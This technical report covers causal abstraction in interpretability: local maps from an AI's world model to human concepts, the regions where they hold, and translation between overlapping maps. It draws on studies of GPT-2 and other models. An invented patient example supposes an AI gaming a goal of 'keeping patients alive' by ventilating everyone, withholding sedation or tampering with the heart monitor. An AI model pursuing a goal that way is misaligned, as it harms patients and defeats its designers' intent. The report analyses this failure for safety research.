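# Combining local maps between an AI's world model and human concepts into one consistent atlas

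## Causal models, human concepts and the map between them

An AI system that predicts or plans needs a representation of its surroundings. The variables and causal relations in that representation make up its *world model*. People describe the same surroundings in their own concepts, such as "alive" or "in debt". Anyone who wants to know what the system represents, or wants it to act on a preference, needs a way to translate the system's variables into those concepts.

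Translating the variables in an AI's world model into human concepts may require several local maps, such as one that works in ordinary situations and another that works where the first fails. Geometry and the theory of causal models provide tools for working out when such maps can be combined into one consistent account. There is little evidence from real neural networks, and most of it dates from 2025 and 2026.

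### Causal models and interventions

A *causal model* is a list of variables, each with a range of possible values and a function, called its mechanism, that computes its value from the values of the others. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) uses a version without probabilities, which suits neural networks because a network's input determines everything the network then computes. A solution is an assignment of values that satisfies all the mechanisms. If no variable influences itself through a loop, the model has exactly one solution.

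An *intervention* (strictly, a hard intervention) replaces the mechanisms of chosen variables with constants and leaves the other mechanisms unchanged. For example, holding a match under a thermometer raises the reading but doesn't change the weather. A causal model includes this fact, which is missing from a table of correlations between thermometer readings and weather.

We can also use interventions to test a claim about what happens inside a network. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) explains the method with a network that takes three digits $x$, $y$, $z$ and returns their sum. Suppose we conjecture that the network first adds $x$ and $y$ and then adds $z$. This conjecture is a small causal model with an intermediate variable $S = x + y$. On the input (1, 2, 3), the causal model returns 6. If we run the model on (1, 2, 3) again but force $S$ to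 9, the value it would have on the input (4, 5, 6), the output becomes 9 + 3 = 12.

The matching operation on the network copies the activations at the supposed location of $S$ from a run on (4, 5, 6) into a run on (1, 2, 3). If the network also answers 12, the conjecture has passed one test. This swap is called an *interchange intervention*. It is a stricter test than a probe, which is a classifier trained to read information out of activations, because a probe can find information that the network never uses.

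### The abstraction map

The *fine model* is the AI's detailed causal model, and the *coarse model* is the simpler causal model stated in human concepts. An *abstraction map*, written $\tau$, is a function from states of the fine model to values of the human concepts. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) uses the term in the same way, for the translation of a network's states into the states of an algorithm. The map usually sends many fine states to one value. Those states form the *fibre* of the value, and the coarse model represents them all identically.

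Plenty of functions from states to concept values are useless as translations. What singles out the good ones is *interventional consistency*:

$$\tau\big(\mathrm{Solve}(M_{\text{fine}}^{\,I})\big) = \mathrm{Solve}\big(M_{\text{coarse}}^{\,\omega(I)}\big)$$

Here $I$ is an intervention on the fine model, $M_{\text{fine}}^{\,I}$ is the fine model after that intervention, and $\mathrm{Solve}$ returns the solution or solutions of a model. The second map, $\omega$, pairs each fine intervention with its counterpart among the concepts. The left side intervenes on the fine model and then abstracts the result, while the right side abstracts the intervention first and then carries it out on the coarse model. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) likewise requires that the order of the two steps make no difference. The equation has to hold for every intervention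 that $\omega$ covers, but it gives no guarantee about any other.

The equation alone does not determine where in the fine model a concept sits. Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, show this with two bits, each standing for one concept. They recode the pair $(x_1, x_2)$ as $(x_1 \oplus x_2,\ x_2)$, where $\oplus$ returns 1 exactly when its two inputs differ. The equation still holds if one recodes the interventions too, but reading the first concept now takes both bits, and the operation "set $x_1$ to 0" becomes "copy the second bit into the first". Most work therefore asks for a *constructive* abstraction, in which each concept depends only on its own separate group of fine variables.

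Trained networks rarely satisfy the equation exactly, so researchers score how nearly they do. The usual score is *interchange intervention accuracy*, the share of interchange interventions after which network and coarse model give the same output:

$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(b,s)\in D} \mathbf{1}\big[\,\text{network's output} = \text{coarse model's output}\,\big]$$

$D$ is a set of input pairs. In each pair, $b$ is the base input that both models run on, and $s$ is the source input that supplies the swapped-in value. The bracket equals 1 if the outputs match and 0 if they don't. Geiger and colleagues treat this as one case of a general recipe, in which the analyst picks a measure of similarity, a probability distribution over interventions and a way of averaging.

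Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, ask what a score of 70% would mean. The coarse model could be mostly right, or it could be thoroughly misleading but happen to give the right output most of the time. The score is an average, so on its own it does not distinguish these cases or show where the model fails.

### Why preferences need the map

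De Blanc (2011) raised the worry about translation before this machinery existed. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* considers an agent whose goal refers to states of its own model of the world, its *ontology*. If the agent adopts a better model, those states may not appear in it, and the old goal may have no definite meaning. De Blanc calls this an *ontological crisis*. His example is an agent that knows classical physics and has the goal of holding a region of space at some temperature. Temperature depends on how atoms move, so if the agent adopts a quantum ontology, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, it is no longer obvious what the goal means.

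De Blanc finds it unsatisfactory to define the goal over the agent's sensory inputs, even though these stay the same whatever the model, because the builders care about changes in the world and any signal is only a proxy for them. He proposes translating the utility function from the old ontology to the new one. If $U$ assigns a utility to each state of the old ontology, and $\phi$ maps states of the new ontology to states of the old, then $U \circ \phi$ ("first apply $\phi$, then $U$") assigns a utility to each new state. To find $\phi$, which may be probabilistic, De Blanc looks for a pair of maps, one in each direction, such that translating a state into the other model, predicting the effect of an action there, and translating back gives nearly the same result as predicting the effect directly. The two models must also predict similar observations. This is closely related to interventional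 consistency, with the agent's actions as the interventions.

De Blanc tried the method on an agent that wants to stand at the right end of a corridor of four squares and then learns that the corridor has five. In the best of ten runs, a simple search mapped each end of the long corridor to the matching end of the short one, and mapped the middle square to each of the two inner squares with a probability of about one half. The translated utility was 1 at the right end and 0 elsewhere, as it should be. The corridor is a very easy case, though, and de Blanc describes the method as ad hoc and intractable for large ontologies.

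The essay *The Pointers Problem* describes the same difficulty with human values. These values concern things like trees and other people's happiness, which are variables people infer rather than raw sense data. Such variables exist inside a human's world model and may match nothing in the AI's, for example if someone values the happiness of ghosts. An AI that reasons with the human's model may predict badly, but if it uses its own, the things the human cares about may be undefined.

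*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) defines a human's ontology as a function that takes a whole course of events and returns how strongly each of a finite set of features is present in it. The human's preferences depend on these features. To act on those preferences, an AI needs an abstraction map that computes the features from its own variables, and it can represent the preferences in those variables only as accurately as the map computes the features.

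### One patient, two maps

A small invented example shows how a map can be good in one place and bad in another. It is simplified medicine. A patient has brain function $c$, sedation $k$ and a ventilator $m$, each either 0 (absent) or 1 (present). Three further variables follow from these:

- heartbeat: $h = c \text{ or } m$
- EEG reading (electrical activity of the brain, recorded at the scalp): $e = c \text{ and not } k$
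- recovery: $R = c$

The model described above is the fine model. The coarse model has one rule, which is that a patient recovers if and only if the patient is alive. Map A determines "alive" from the heartbeat, and map B determines it from the EEG. Both maps leave recovery unchanged.

| $c$ | $k$ | $m$ | $h$ | $e$ | $R$ | Map A predicts recovery | Map B predicts recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
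| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0, correct | 0, correct |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1, **wrong** | 0, correct |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0, correct | 0, correct |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1, **wrong** | 0, correct |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1, correct | 1, correct |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1, correct | 1, correct |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1, correct | 0, **wrong** |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1, correct | 0, **wrong** |

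Each row is an intervention that fixes $c$, $k$ and $m$, so each row tests the consistency equation once. In the second row, under map A, intervening on the fine model gives a heartbeat and no recovery, which abstracts to "alive, does not recover". Abstracting first gives the intervention "make the patient alive", and the coarse model's result is "recovers", so the two sides of the equation differ. Map A fails in this way whenever a ventilator keeps the heart going without brain function, and map B fails whenever sedation silences the EEG of a working brain.

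If all eight rows count equally, each map scores 75%. The equal scores don't show that map A is perfect on a ward without ventilators and map B is perfect on a ward without sedation.

When a map is used to define a preference, where it is wrong matters more than how often, because optimising for the preference pushes the AI towards the states where the map is wrong. Suppose an AI has the goal of keeping patients alive. If it uses map A to judge who is alive, it can achieve the goal for every patient by switching on a ventilator, whatever the state of the patient's brain. If it uses map B, it has a reason to withhold sedation, because a sedated patient would count as dead.

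The equations leave out much of the physiology. A ventilator supplies oxygen but does not drive the heart, and recovery depends on far more than brain function. But clinicians do know both failures. *Role of Clinical and Multimodality Neuroimaging in the Evaluation of Brain Death* notes that life support can sustain breathing and circulation in a patient with brain death. According to *Ancillary tests for brain death*, the EEG assesses only the cortex, and sedation or low body temperature can distort it.

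### Why one map may not be enough

In the patient example, a map that reads "alive" off $c$ is perfect. But a map that reads only the two monitors, $h$ and $e$, can't be right everywhere. Four rows of the table show a heartbeat and a silent EEG, and the patient recovers in only two of them, yet the map must assign all four the same value. A map that also reads $k$ and $m$ resolves every case except the sedated patient on a ventilator, whose monitors show the same thing with or without brain function. Whether any single map is right everywhere therefore depends on which variables it can read.

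A human concept can also combine conditions that later become separable. When nothing could keep a heart beating for long after the brain had failed, people rarely had to decide whether "alive" depended on the heart or the brain. *What happens in the brain when we die?* recounts how, in 1968, a committee at Harvard Medical School proposed loss of brain function as a criterion of death in addition to loss of heart function. The model statute behind many US state laws now recognises either criterion, according to *Addressing the Problem of Brain Death Misdiagnosis*. Physicians who apply the brain criterion must first rule out conditions that mimic brain death, which in the terms used above means checking that the patient is in a state where the map works.

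A further reason comes from trained networks. Pîslar and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 small, an early language model, to add three numbers between 1 and 10, and tested several coarse models at each of its twelve layers. The network represented the three numbers separately up to layer 4 and only their sum by layer 11. In between, models such as "the first two numbers are already added" fitted partly, and only the trivial model, which specifies no intermediate steps, fitted perfectly. Pîslar and colleagues conclude that at these layers the network represents different quantities for different inputs.

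They therefore assigned different inputs to different coarse models. On a second task, with 64 logical expressions, no single model covered more than half of the inputs at perfect accuracy, while one combination covered 75% and another 88%. Some gain was inevitable, because the procedure starts with the inputs that the best single model handles and adds more. The size of the gain is still informative, although the evidence comes from a small network on toy tasks.

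If no single map will do, the alternative is an *atlas*. An atlas of the globe uses overlapping flat maps because no single one can show the whole surface without a tear, and neighbouring maps must agree about the places they share. Here, a *chart* is an abstraction map together with the region where it is supposed to hold. An atlas is a set of charts that covers the relevant part of the world model and whose translations are consistent where the charts overlap. In mathematics, the sheaf condition is the requirement that pieces which agree on their overlaps combine into exactly one whole.

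*A Gauge Theory of Superposition* (Javidnia, 2026) already describes interpretability as an "atlas construction problem", and argues from measurements on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model that one global dictionary of features can fail across contexts. But its charts are clusters of activations with their own coordinate axes, not maps to human concepts that have passed interventional tests, so its results apply to problems like the patient's only by analogy.

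## A local map and the region where it holds

In the patient example, map A works for patients who are not on ventilators, and map B works for patients who are not sedated. Neither map is safe to use until someone specifies where it works, and a list of patients is not enough to do that.

### What a chart contains

In a chart, the abstraction map comes with a *region*: a set $U$ of fine-model states and a set $\mathcal{I}$ of permitted interventions, which always includes doing nothing. Write $I(s)$ for the state that results from carrying out intervention $I$ in state $s$. The targeted variables take their new values, the other inputs keep their old ones, and the mechanisms determine the rest. The chart holds if every $s$ in $U$ and every $I$ in $\mathcal{I}$ satisfy

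$$I(s) \in U \qquad\text{and}\qquad \tau\big(I(s)\big) = \omega(I)\big(\tau(s)\big).$$

The equation adds a starting state to the interventional consistency condition. The condition to its left, *closure under interventions*, requires that no permitted intervention take the system out of the region.

The word "chart" comes from geometry, but the theory of causal abstraction already contains most of this definition. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger and colleagues let $\tau$ and $\omega$ be partial functions, defined for only some states and interventions, and require consistency only for interventions on which $\omega$ is defined. They map any state outside the domain of $\tau$ to a dummy value that is not a state of the coarse model. The consistency equation therefore fails if a permitted intervention leads out of the domain, so the definition already requires closure. *What is causal about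 causal models and representations?* (2025) also defines a causal model's validity relative to a set of interventions, and gives examples in which a change of variables makes a valid model invalid, or the reverse. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) says that two models related in this way agree on hypothetical statements as well as factual ones, so a chart supports both kinds of statement inside its region.

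For map A, let $U$ be the four rows of the patient table with $m = 0$, and let $\mathcal{I}$ contain the interventions that set $c$ or $k$. Setting $c$ to 0 stops the heartbeat and rules out recovery, which matches the coarse model's prediction for a patient who dies. Setting $k$ affects neither heartbeat nor recovery, so it corresponds to doing nothing in the coarse model. Map A therefore holds on $U$ under the interventions in $\mathcal{I}$. The same check shows that map B holds on the four rows with $k = 0$, under interventions that set $c$ or $m$.

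Suppose we force $h$ to 0 in a patient who has brain function and no ventilator. Recovery in this invented model depends on $c$ alone, so the intervention is more like unplugging the heart monitor than stopping the heart. Map A returns "dead", yet the patient recovers, which the coarse model rules out. Choosing a different counterpart for the intervention doesn't help. "Make the patient dead but force recovery" would fit this patient, but it would be wrong about a patient without brain function, who does not recover. Because $m$ is still 0 in both cases, the states alone can't mark out where map A works. Chart A is valid only if its list of interventions excludes "force $h$".

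Map A fails when $h$ is forced, because a heartbeat is an effect of brain function and recovery depends on brain function itself. Map A is therefore not a constructive abstraction, since the rules for those consider interventions on the variables the map reads, here $h$ and $R$. It does work under interventions on $c$ and $k$, but it ignores those variables. Map A is good enough for a doctor who only treats patients, but not for an AI that has the goal of keeping patients alive and can tamper with the monitor.

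### When two charts leave a gap

A set of charts *covers* a part of the world model if every state in that part belongs to some region and every intervention of interest, including combinations, is permitted in a region that contains the starting state. Charts can permit two interventions separately without permitting their combination. For example, a patient with neither sedation nor a ventilator belongs to both regions. Chart A permits sedating the patient and chart B permits ventilating the patient, but doing both leads to $k = m = 1$, which lies in neither region.

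Two rows of the table have $k = m = 1$. In both, the ventilator keeps the heart going, so map A returns "alive", and the sedative silences the EEG, so map B returns "dead". One of the maps is right in each row, but the monitor readings are the same in both, so they can't show which. Covering these patients requires a third chart based on something else, such as $c$ itself.

Each of the two regions is closed under its own interventions, but their union is not. The order of the steps doesn't matter, because hard interventions on different variables give the same result in either order. Geiger and colleagues build their theory on collections of interventions with this property, together with a rule that the later of two interventions on the same variable overrides the earlier one. These collections are closed under combination, but $\omega$ may be defined on only part of one, so two interventions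 can both be on a chart's list while their combination is not.

Someone might try to close the gap by declaring that each map's region is simply all the rows where it is right. Map A is right in six rows and map B in six, and together these cover all eight. But closure now fails. A sedated, ventilated patient with brain function belongs to the enlarged region of map A, and drops out of it if the brain function goes, so the chart can no longer permit interventions on $c$. To know which map to use for such a patient, one would also have to know $c$ already, and that is what the maps were for. (Shrinking regions until any map is valid somewhere is an extreme version of the same move.)

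### Interventions that leave the natural states

Closure is a practical problem for anyone who tests maps on a neural network. Interchange interventions splice together activations from two runs, which may produce a state that the network never reaches by itself. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a short proof in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. If the natural states of some class fill a disc of radius $r$ centred at the origin, then combining the first coordinate of the state $(r, 0)$ with the second coordinate of the state $(0, r)$ gives $(r, r)$, which is $r\sqrt{2}$ from the centre and so outside the disc. According to their general version of the proof, the only shapes that avoid this problem are boxes with sides parallel to the axes, because every mixture of coordinates from states in such a box is also in the box.

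They also measured the effect for three common methods. The first shifts activations along an average difference. The second replaces them with the reconstructions of a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to split activations into many separate features. The third is a version of Distributed Alignment Search, which searches for a rotation of the activations under which a few directions behave like one variable of the coarse model. In all three cases, the altered states were further from the natural ones than two samples of natural states were from each other.

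Grant and colleagues stress that this doesn't invalidate the methods. The departure is harmless to claims about overall behaviour if it lies along directions that don't affect any later computation. It is harmful if it activates pathways that are inactive in normal operation, because the network may then give the predicted answer through a mechanism unrelated to how it normally works. Their examples of the harmful kind are synthetic, so how often it happens in large models is an open question. For a chart, one can either enlarge $U$ to include the spliced states, in which case the map must also be right about them, or restrict $\mathcal{I}$ to swaps that stay among natural states. If a test doesn't distinguish natural states from spliced ones, it is unclear which region it has tested.

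### Cutting by input, by internal state or by variable

Researchers have drawn regions in several ways, and the differences matter once interventions are involved.

A region can be defined by input, as a set of prompts or other inputs, or by internal state, as a set of activation patterns like the clusters that serve as charts in Javidnia's work. After an intervention, a case can be in one region but not the other. If a nurse switches on a ventilator after admission, map A stops working for that patient. The patient is still in the region "patients admitted without a ventilator", which is defined by input, but has correctly left "patients not on a ventilator now", which is defined by state. Similarly, an interchange intervention changes a network's activations while its input stays the same, so a set of inputs doesn't by itself determine which internal states the map has to handle.

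A region defined by a choice of variables leaves out part of the fine model. *Causal Abstraction Learning based on the Semantic Embedding Principle* (2025) defines an abstraction by first selecting a subset of "relevant" fine variables, and only these take part in the map. Geiger and colleagues similarly allow a group of "forgotten" variables that belong to no concept. In their construction, $\omega$ is undefined for interventions on these variables, so the choice of variables also restricts the permitted interventions. It doesn't restrict the states in the same way, because the forgotten variables still take values and influence the others.

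### The search for inputs on which a map is perfect

The oldest of these approaches for neural networks defines the region by input. In 2021, Geiger and colleagues studied a network based on the language model BERT that classified whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The sentences contained many quantifiers and negations, as in "every baker eats no bread". Each coarse model computed one intermediate result, such as the relation between the object phrases of the two sentences, and used it to reach the answer.

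No coarse model fitted everywhere, so they looked for the largest set of inputs on which one fitted perfectly. They sampled 1,000 sentence pairs that the network judged correctly and ran the interchange intervention on all one million ordered combinations of them. They then drew a graph with the 1,000 examples as nodes and an edge between two examples if the swap gave the predicted answer in both directions. A set of inputs on which the coarse model is perfect is a *clique* of this graph, meaning a set of nodes that are all joined to each other. They also required each clique to contain at least one swap that should change the answer, since otherwise a set could pass just because none of its swaps should change the answer.

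For almost all the intermediate steps, they found cliques of significant size in the BERT-based network, and much smaller ones in a weaker network of an older type. They state that their analysis is valid only on these subsets. In this report's terms, each clique is the input side of one chart's region, and the rest of the input space has no chart.

### Dividing the inputs among several causal models

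Pîslar and colleagues went from one region to several. They consider the clique criterion too rigid, because a single failed swap makes the whole test fail, and they wanted to cover the remaining inputs with other coarse models. Their *combined causal model* divides the inputs into non-overlapping cells and assigns one coarse model to each. For any input, only the intermediate variables of its cell's model are active, and all the others take a null value. Their example is a network that might add $x$ and $y$ first if $x$ is at most 3, $y$ and $z$ first if $x$ is between 4 and 6, and all three numbers at once if $x$ is larger.

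After fine-tuning, GPT-2 small solved both toy tasks perfectly. The addition task has 1,000 inputs. The other task has 64, each a Boolean expression that joins two truth values with "and" or "or", with an optional negation on each value and on the whole expression. For each coarse model, Distributed Alignment Search located the intermediate variable in a subspace of the network's activations.

1. For each coarse model, run the swap on every pair of inputs. Give the pair a weight of 1 if the swap succeeds in both directions, ½ if it succeeds in one, and 0 if it fails in both. The model's accuracy on a set of inputs is the average weight over all pairs in the set.
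2. Still for each coarse model, rank the inputs by how well they pair with the others, and add them to a set in that order for as long as the accuracy stays at or above a chosen threshold $\lambda$.
3. Give the largest of the resulting sets to its coarse model as a cell, remove those inputs from consideration, and repeat with what remains.
4. When no model can take any more inputs, give the leftovers to the trivial model, which has no intermediate steps and so can't be wrong about them.

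If $\lambda = 1$, each cell is a clique similar to the 2021 cliques. The procedure is greedy. It takes the biggest set it can find at each stage and never goes back, so it may miss a better division. It also reuses subspaces learned from the whole task, whereas a map fitted to its own cell might hold on a larger cell.

The trivial model makes perfect accuracy cheap, since one can always assign every input to it and learn nothing. Pîslar and colleagues therefore report a second quantity, the *strength* of a combined model:

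$$\text{strength} = 1 - \frac{\text{number of inputs left to the trivial model}}{\text{number of all inputs}}$$

Strength falls as the threshold for accuracy, called *faithfulness*, rises. The experiments used thresholds of 1, 0.95, 0.9 and 0.8. The analysis of the addition task looked at layer 7, where no single account works. Combining two accounts, such as "the last number is stored separately" for some inputs and "the last two numbers are already added" for others, covered more inputs at high faithfulness than either account alone. Combining all the accounts covered the most.

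The Boolean results come from layer 10. At perfect faithfulness, single models covered about half of the inputs or less. The combination that covered 75% used the first truth value after its own negation, together with either the raw truth value or the operator in front of it. The combination that covered 88% used that operator and the truth value after both the inner and the outer negation. At a threshold of 0.8, combining models didn't help because each model alone already covered all the inputs.

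The last result means that the region where a map holds depends on the threshold chosen. The same map of the same network holds everywhere at a threshold of 0.8, but on half of the inputs or fewer at 1. In the patient example, maps A and B each score 75% over the eight rows, so either one is enough if the threshold is 75%. The number of charts a network needs therefore means little unless the threshold is also reported.

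The percentages also call for some caution because the greedy procedure, unlike the 2021 search, doesn't require at least one swap that should change the answer. Half of the 64 expressions share any given setting of an operator, so the percentages don't rule out a cell of 32 expressions that reaches the threshold without a single swap that alters the stored value.

### What the cells leave untested

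Pîslar and colleagues partition the inputs into disjoint cells, with a chart on each. This is less than an atlas, because there are no overlaps on which to check whether two charts agree.

Swaps between inputs from different cells might supply the missing test, but Pîslar and colleagues report no score for them. A cell's accuracy is an average over only the pairs inside that cell. The omission is large, because if two models divided the 64 Boolean inputs evenly, 2,048 of the 4,032 ordered pairs would have one input from each cell.

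It is also unclear what the combined model predicts for such pairs. For example, their illustrative division by the size of $x$ puts the base input (2, 5, 1) in the cell where the model adds $x + y$ first, and the source input (5, 4, 3) in the cell where it adds $y + z$ first. The variable for $x + y$ is therefore null in the source run, and copying it into the base run leaves nothing to add to $z$, so the output is undefined. Copying $y + z = 7$ instead should leave the output at 8, because the base run doesn't use that variable. This last prediction is testable, since the network has activations at both locations whatever the input. A change in the output would be evidence against the claim that the network keeps the two ways of adding separate.

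The scores from Step 1 could be used to study overlaps. They cover every coarse model on all pairs of inputs, so one could grow the largest set for each model separately and see which inputs belong to more than one set. Step 3 discards this information by removing inputs once they have been assigned to a model. The procedure also returns lists of inputs, not a rule. Lists are enough if the task has 1,000 inputs and one can enumerate them all, but a user of a large language model needs to know which chart applies to a prompt that nobody has tested.

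### Regions without sharp borders

Later work on larger models suggests that dividing inputs into separate cells is too simple. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) studied how language models answer questions such as "Who loves pie?" after reading a list of who loves what. In nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, they found that the usual account holds at the beginning and end of the list, where the model finds the position of "pie" and retrieves the name at that position. In the middle of a list of twenty groups, position accounts for only about 20% of the behaviour. There, the model also looks up the name through the word paired with it and uses a direct pointer to the name.

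Like Pîslar and colleagues, Gur-Arieh and colleagues combine several causal models, but they add the three contributions together on every input, with weights that depend on position. For one 2-billion-parameter network on one task, the combined model's predictions had a similarity of 0.95 to the network's own, on a scale from 0 to 1. The model based on position alone scored 0.44, below the 0.5 for uniform guessing. This is strong evidence that the positional map holds only in a limited region, and some evidence that the region ends gradually. The mechanisms also strengthen or suppress one another when they point to nearby places in the list, which a division into separate cells can't represent.

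Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, found similar limits for *circuits*, small sets of network components and connections that can reproduce a behaviour. A circuit is not an abstraction map, because it locates a computation without translating it into concepts, but we can still ask where it holds. They wrote several variants of each of four tasks, found a circuit for each variant in up to three models, and tested it on other variants of the same task. Out of 136 pairs of variants, circuits carried over in both directions for 43, in one direction for 86, and in neither for 7. In one model, the circuit for questions about the first item in a list reproduced 93% of the full model's performance on those questions, but only 27% on questions about the eighth item. The overlap between circuits shrank steadily as the positions moved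 apart, again without a sharp border.

They also found that a high score across a region doesn't show that a single mechanism is at work there. They mixed arithmetic problems with questions about which object is in which box, two tasks for which the network uses different circuits. The arithmetic circuit scored −0.17 on the box questions, worse than a network with the whole circuit disabled. Yet a single circuit found on the mixture scored 0.92 on arithmetic and 0.70 on the boxes, as good as or better than the specialised circuits. Nearly all of its connections came from one or both of those circuits. Rai and colleagues propose first grouping the inputs by which connections matter for each, then looking for a circuit in each group. This has the advantage of drawing the regions before anyone knows where a circuit will succeed, though they treat the groups only as hypotheses about where the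 mechanism changes.

### How these charts differ from charts on a manifold

A *manifold* is a space that looks flat in every small enough region, as the surface of the Earth does. A chart on a manifold gives each point in its region its own coordinates, so the coordinates identify the point. An abstraction map has no inverse that recovers the state from the result. The map for chart A sends the four states in its region to two results, "alive and recovers" and "dead and does not recover". The fibre of each result, meaning the states sent to it, contains one state with sedation and one without, which the concepts don't distinguish.

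Some translations between causal models do have an inverse. Geiger and colleagues call these bijective, and give the example of rotating the axes used to describe a network's activations, which loses no information. They contrast these with constructive abstraction, which they divide into forgetting variables, merging several variables into one, and merging values. Of these three steps, forgetting variables and merging values lose information. Distributed Alignment Search uses both types of translation. It first finds a rotation, then keeps only some of the rotated directions. The geometric comparison is exact for the rotation but fails when directions are dropped.

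The loss matters once there are two charts. On a manifold, one can always translate between them on their overlap by going from the first set of coordinates back to the point and then to the second set. With abstraction maps, going back gives a whole fibre instead of a single point, and the other map may take different values on that fibre. For example, the fibre of "alive and recovers" in chart A contains a sedated patient, whom map B would map to "dead", and an unsedated one, whom it would map to "alive". One can translate between maps A and B on their overlap only because the region of chart B excludes the sedated patient.

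## Translating between two maps where their regions overlap

Two charts that apply to the same state may describe it in different terms. One may use "alive" where the other uses "1", or may divide living patients into "conscious" and "unconscious". To check whether the charts agree, we need a rule that converts one chart's values into the other's.

### Transition maps on a manifold

In geometry this rule always exists. Let $\varphi_1$ and $\varphi_2$ be two charts of a manifold, with regions $U_1$ and $U_2$. The *transition map* from the first chart to the second is

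$$\varphi_2 \circ \varphi_1^{-1},$$

where $\varphi_1^{-1}$ takes the coordinates of a point in $U_1 \cap U_2$ back to the point. A map of Europe and a map of Russia both show Moscow, so we can turn a grid reference for Moscow on one map into a grid reference on the other. Both charts have inverses, so the transition map has one too.

An abstraction map has no such inverse, because going back from a value gives a whole fibre, the set of all points that map to that value. We can still look for a function that translates between the two maps as a transition map would, but we have to check that it exists.

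### The fibre condition

The *overlap* of charts 1 and 2 consists of the states in both regions, $O = U_1 \cap U_2$, together with the interventions that both charts permit. A transition map from chart 1 to chart 2 is a function $t_{12}$ such that

$$\tau_2(s) = t_{12}\big(\tau_1(s)\big) \quad\text{for every } s \text{ in } O.$$

The transition map $t_{12}$ exists exactly when $\tau_2$ is constant on every fibre of $\tau_1$ within the overlap. This is an elementary fact about functions. If $t_{12}$ exists and two states in the overlap have the same value under $\tau_1$, then $t_{12}$ sends that value to the $\tau_2$ value of both states, so they also agree under $\tau_2$. Conversely, if $\tau_2$ is constant on each fibre, we can define $t_{12}(v)$ as the value that $\tau_2$ takes on the fibre of $v$. No other definition is possible, so $t_{12}$ is unique on the values that $\tau_1$ takes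 in the overlap.

The fibres of each map divide the overlap into cells. If $t_{12}$ exists, each cell of map 1 lies inside a cell of map 2, and the reverse holds if $t_{21}$ exists. Translation therefore works in both directions exactly when the two maps have the same cells.

In the patient example, the overlap of charts A and B contains the two patients who are neither sedated nor on a ventilator. Both maps return "alive" for the patient with brain function and "dead" for the one without, so translation works in both directions.

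Geiger and colleagues encounter the same condition when they prepare a network for interchange interventions. They label the network's internal states by running an input through both the network and the coarse model, then giving the internal state the value of the matching coarse variable. If two inputs produce the same internal state but different coarse values, the label is ambiguous, and the coarse model is not an abstraction of the network under that alignment.

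In geometry, a *foliation* matches fibres more closely than ordinary charts do. It divides a manifold into layers, somewhat like the pages of a book, and each of its charts has some coordinates that run along the layers and others that run across them. Where two of these charts overlap, the across-layer coordinates in one must depend only on the across-layer coordinates in the other. This is the fibre condition, with layers as fibres. For a neural network, this is still only an analogy, because the states that share a concept value may form scattered patches instead of smooth layers.

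### Six states and three maps

Suppose that the overlap has six states and that three maps label them as follows.

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 | State 5 | State 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map 1 | a | a | b | b | c | c |
| Map 2 | p | p | q | q | q | q |
| Map 3 | x | x | x | y | y | y |

The translation from map 1 to map 2 sends a to p, and both b and c to q. There is no translation back, because q covers both states labeled b and states labeled c in map 1.

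Neither map 1 nor map 3 can be translated into the other. Map 1's value b covers states 3 and 4, which map 3 separates, and map 3's value x covers states 2 and 3, which map 1 separates.

Two maps always have a *common refinement*, the division we get by recording both values. For maps 1 and 3 it has four cells: {1, 2}, {3}, {4} and {5, 6}. They also have a *common coarsening*, the most detailed division into which both maps translate. We find it by putting together any two states that share a cell in either map, then merging overlapping groups until none overlap. Map 1 joins 1 to 2, 3 to 4 and 5 to 6, while map 3 joins 2 to 3 and 4 to 5. All six states end up in one cell, so the common coarsening is trivial.

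The lack of a translation doesn't mean that maps 1 and 3 contradict each other. One map might sort patients by age and the other by diagnosis, and both could be right. The maps contradict each other only if both are supposed to report the same concept.

Removing just state 3 from the overlap makes map 1 translatable into map 3 and gives maps 2 and 3 the same cells. Shrinking the overlap can often produce agreement in this way, but the agreement then covers fewer cases.

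### Grades of agreement

The strictest grade is agreement on values, where $\tau_1(s) = \tau_2(s)$ throughout the overlap. Maps A and B agree in this way for patients who are neither sedated nor on a ventilator.

Agreement up to relabelling is slightly weaker, because the cells are the same but their names differ. Translation loses no information as long as one keeps a record of which names correspond. Two charts can meet this grade fully even if one uses "1" for living patients and the other uses "1" for dead ones, but an AI that copied a goal from one chart to the other without translating it would pursue the opposite. For whole causal models, Geiger and colleagues prove that any one-to-one recoding of the states gives a second model that is interventionally consistent with the first, if one recodes the interventions to match.

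If one map is finer than the other, we can translate only from the finer map to the coarser one. Geiger and colleagues use a well-known example from philosophy, a bird trained to peck at anything red. A map that distinguishes crimson from scarlet can be translated into one that has only "red". The coarser map explains the pecking better here, because saying that crimson causes it wrongly suggests that scarlet would not.

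The translation $t_{12}$, which sends values of the fine map to values of the coarse map, carries preferences in the opposite direction. If $U$ assigns a utility to each value of the coarse map, then $U \circ t_{12}$ assigns one to each value of the fine map. De Blanc used this construction to carry a goal into a new ontology. But a preference for crimson over scarlet can't be carried from the fine map to the coarse one if the coarse map has only "red".

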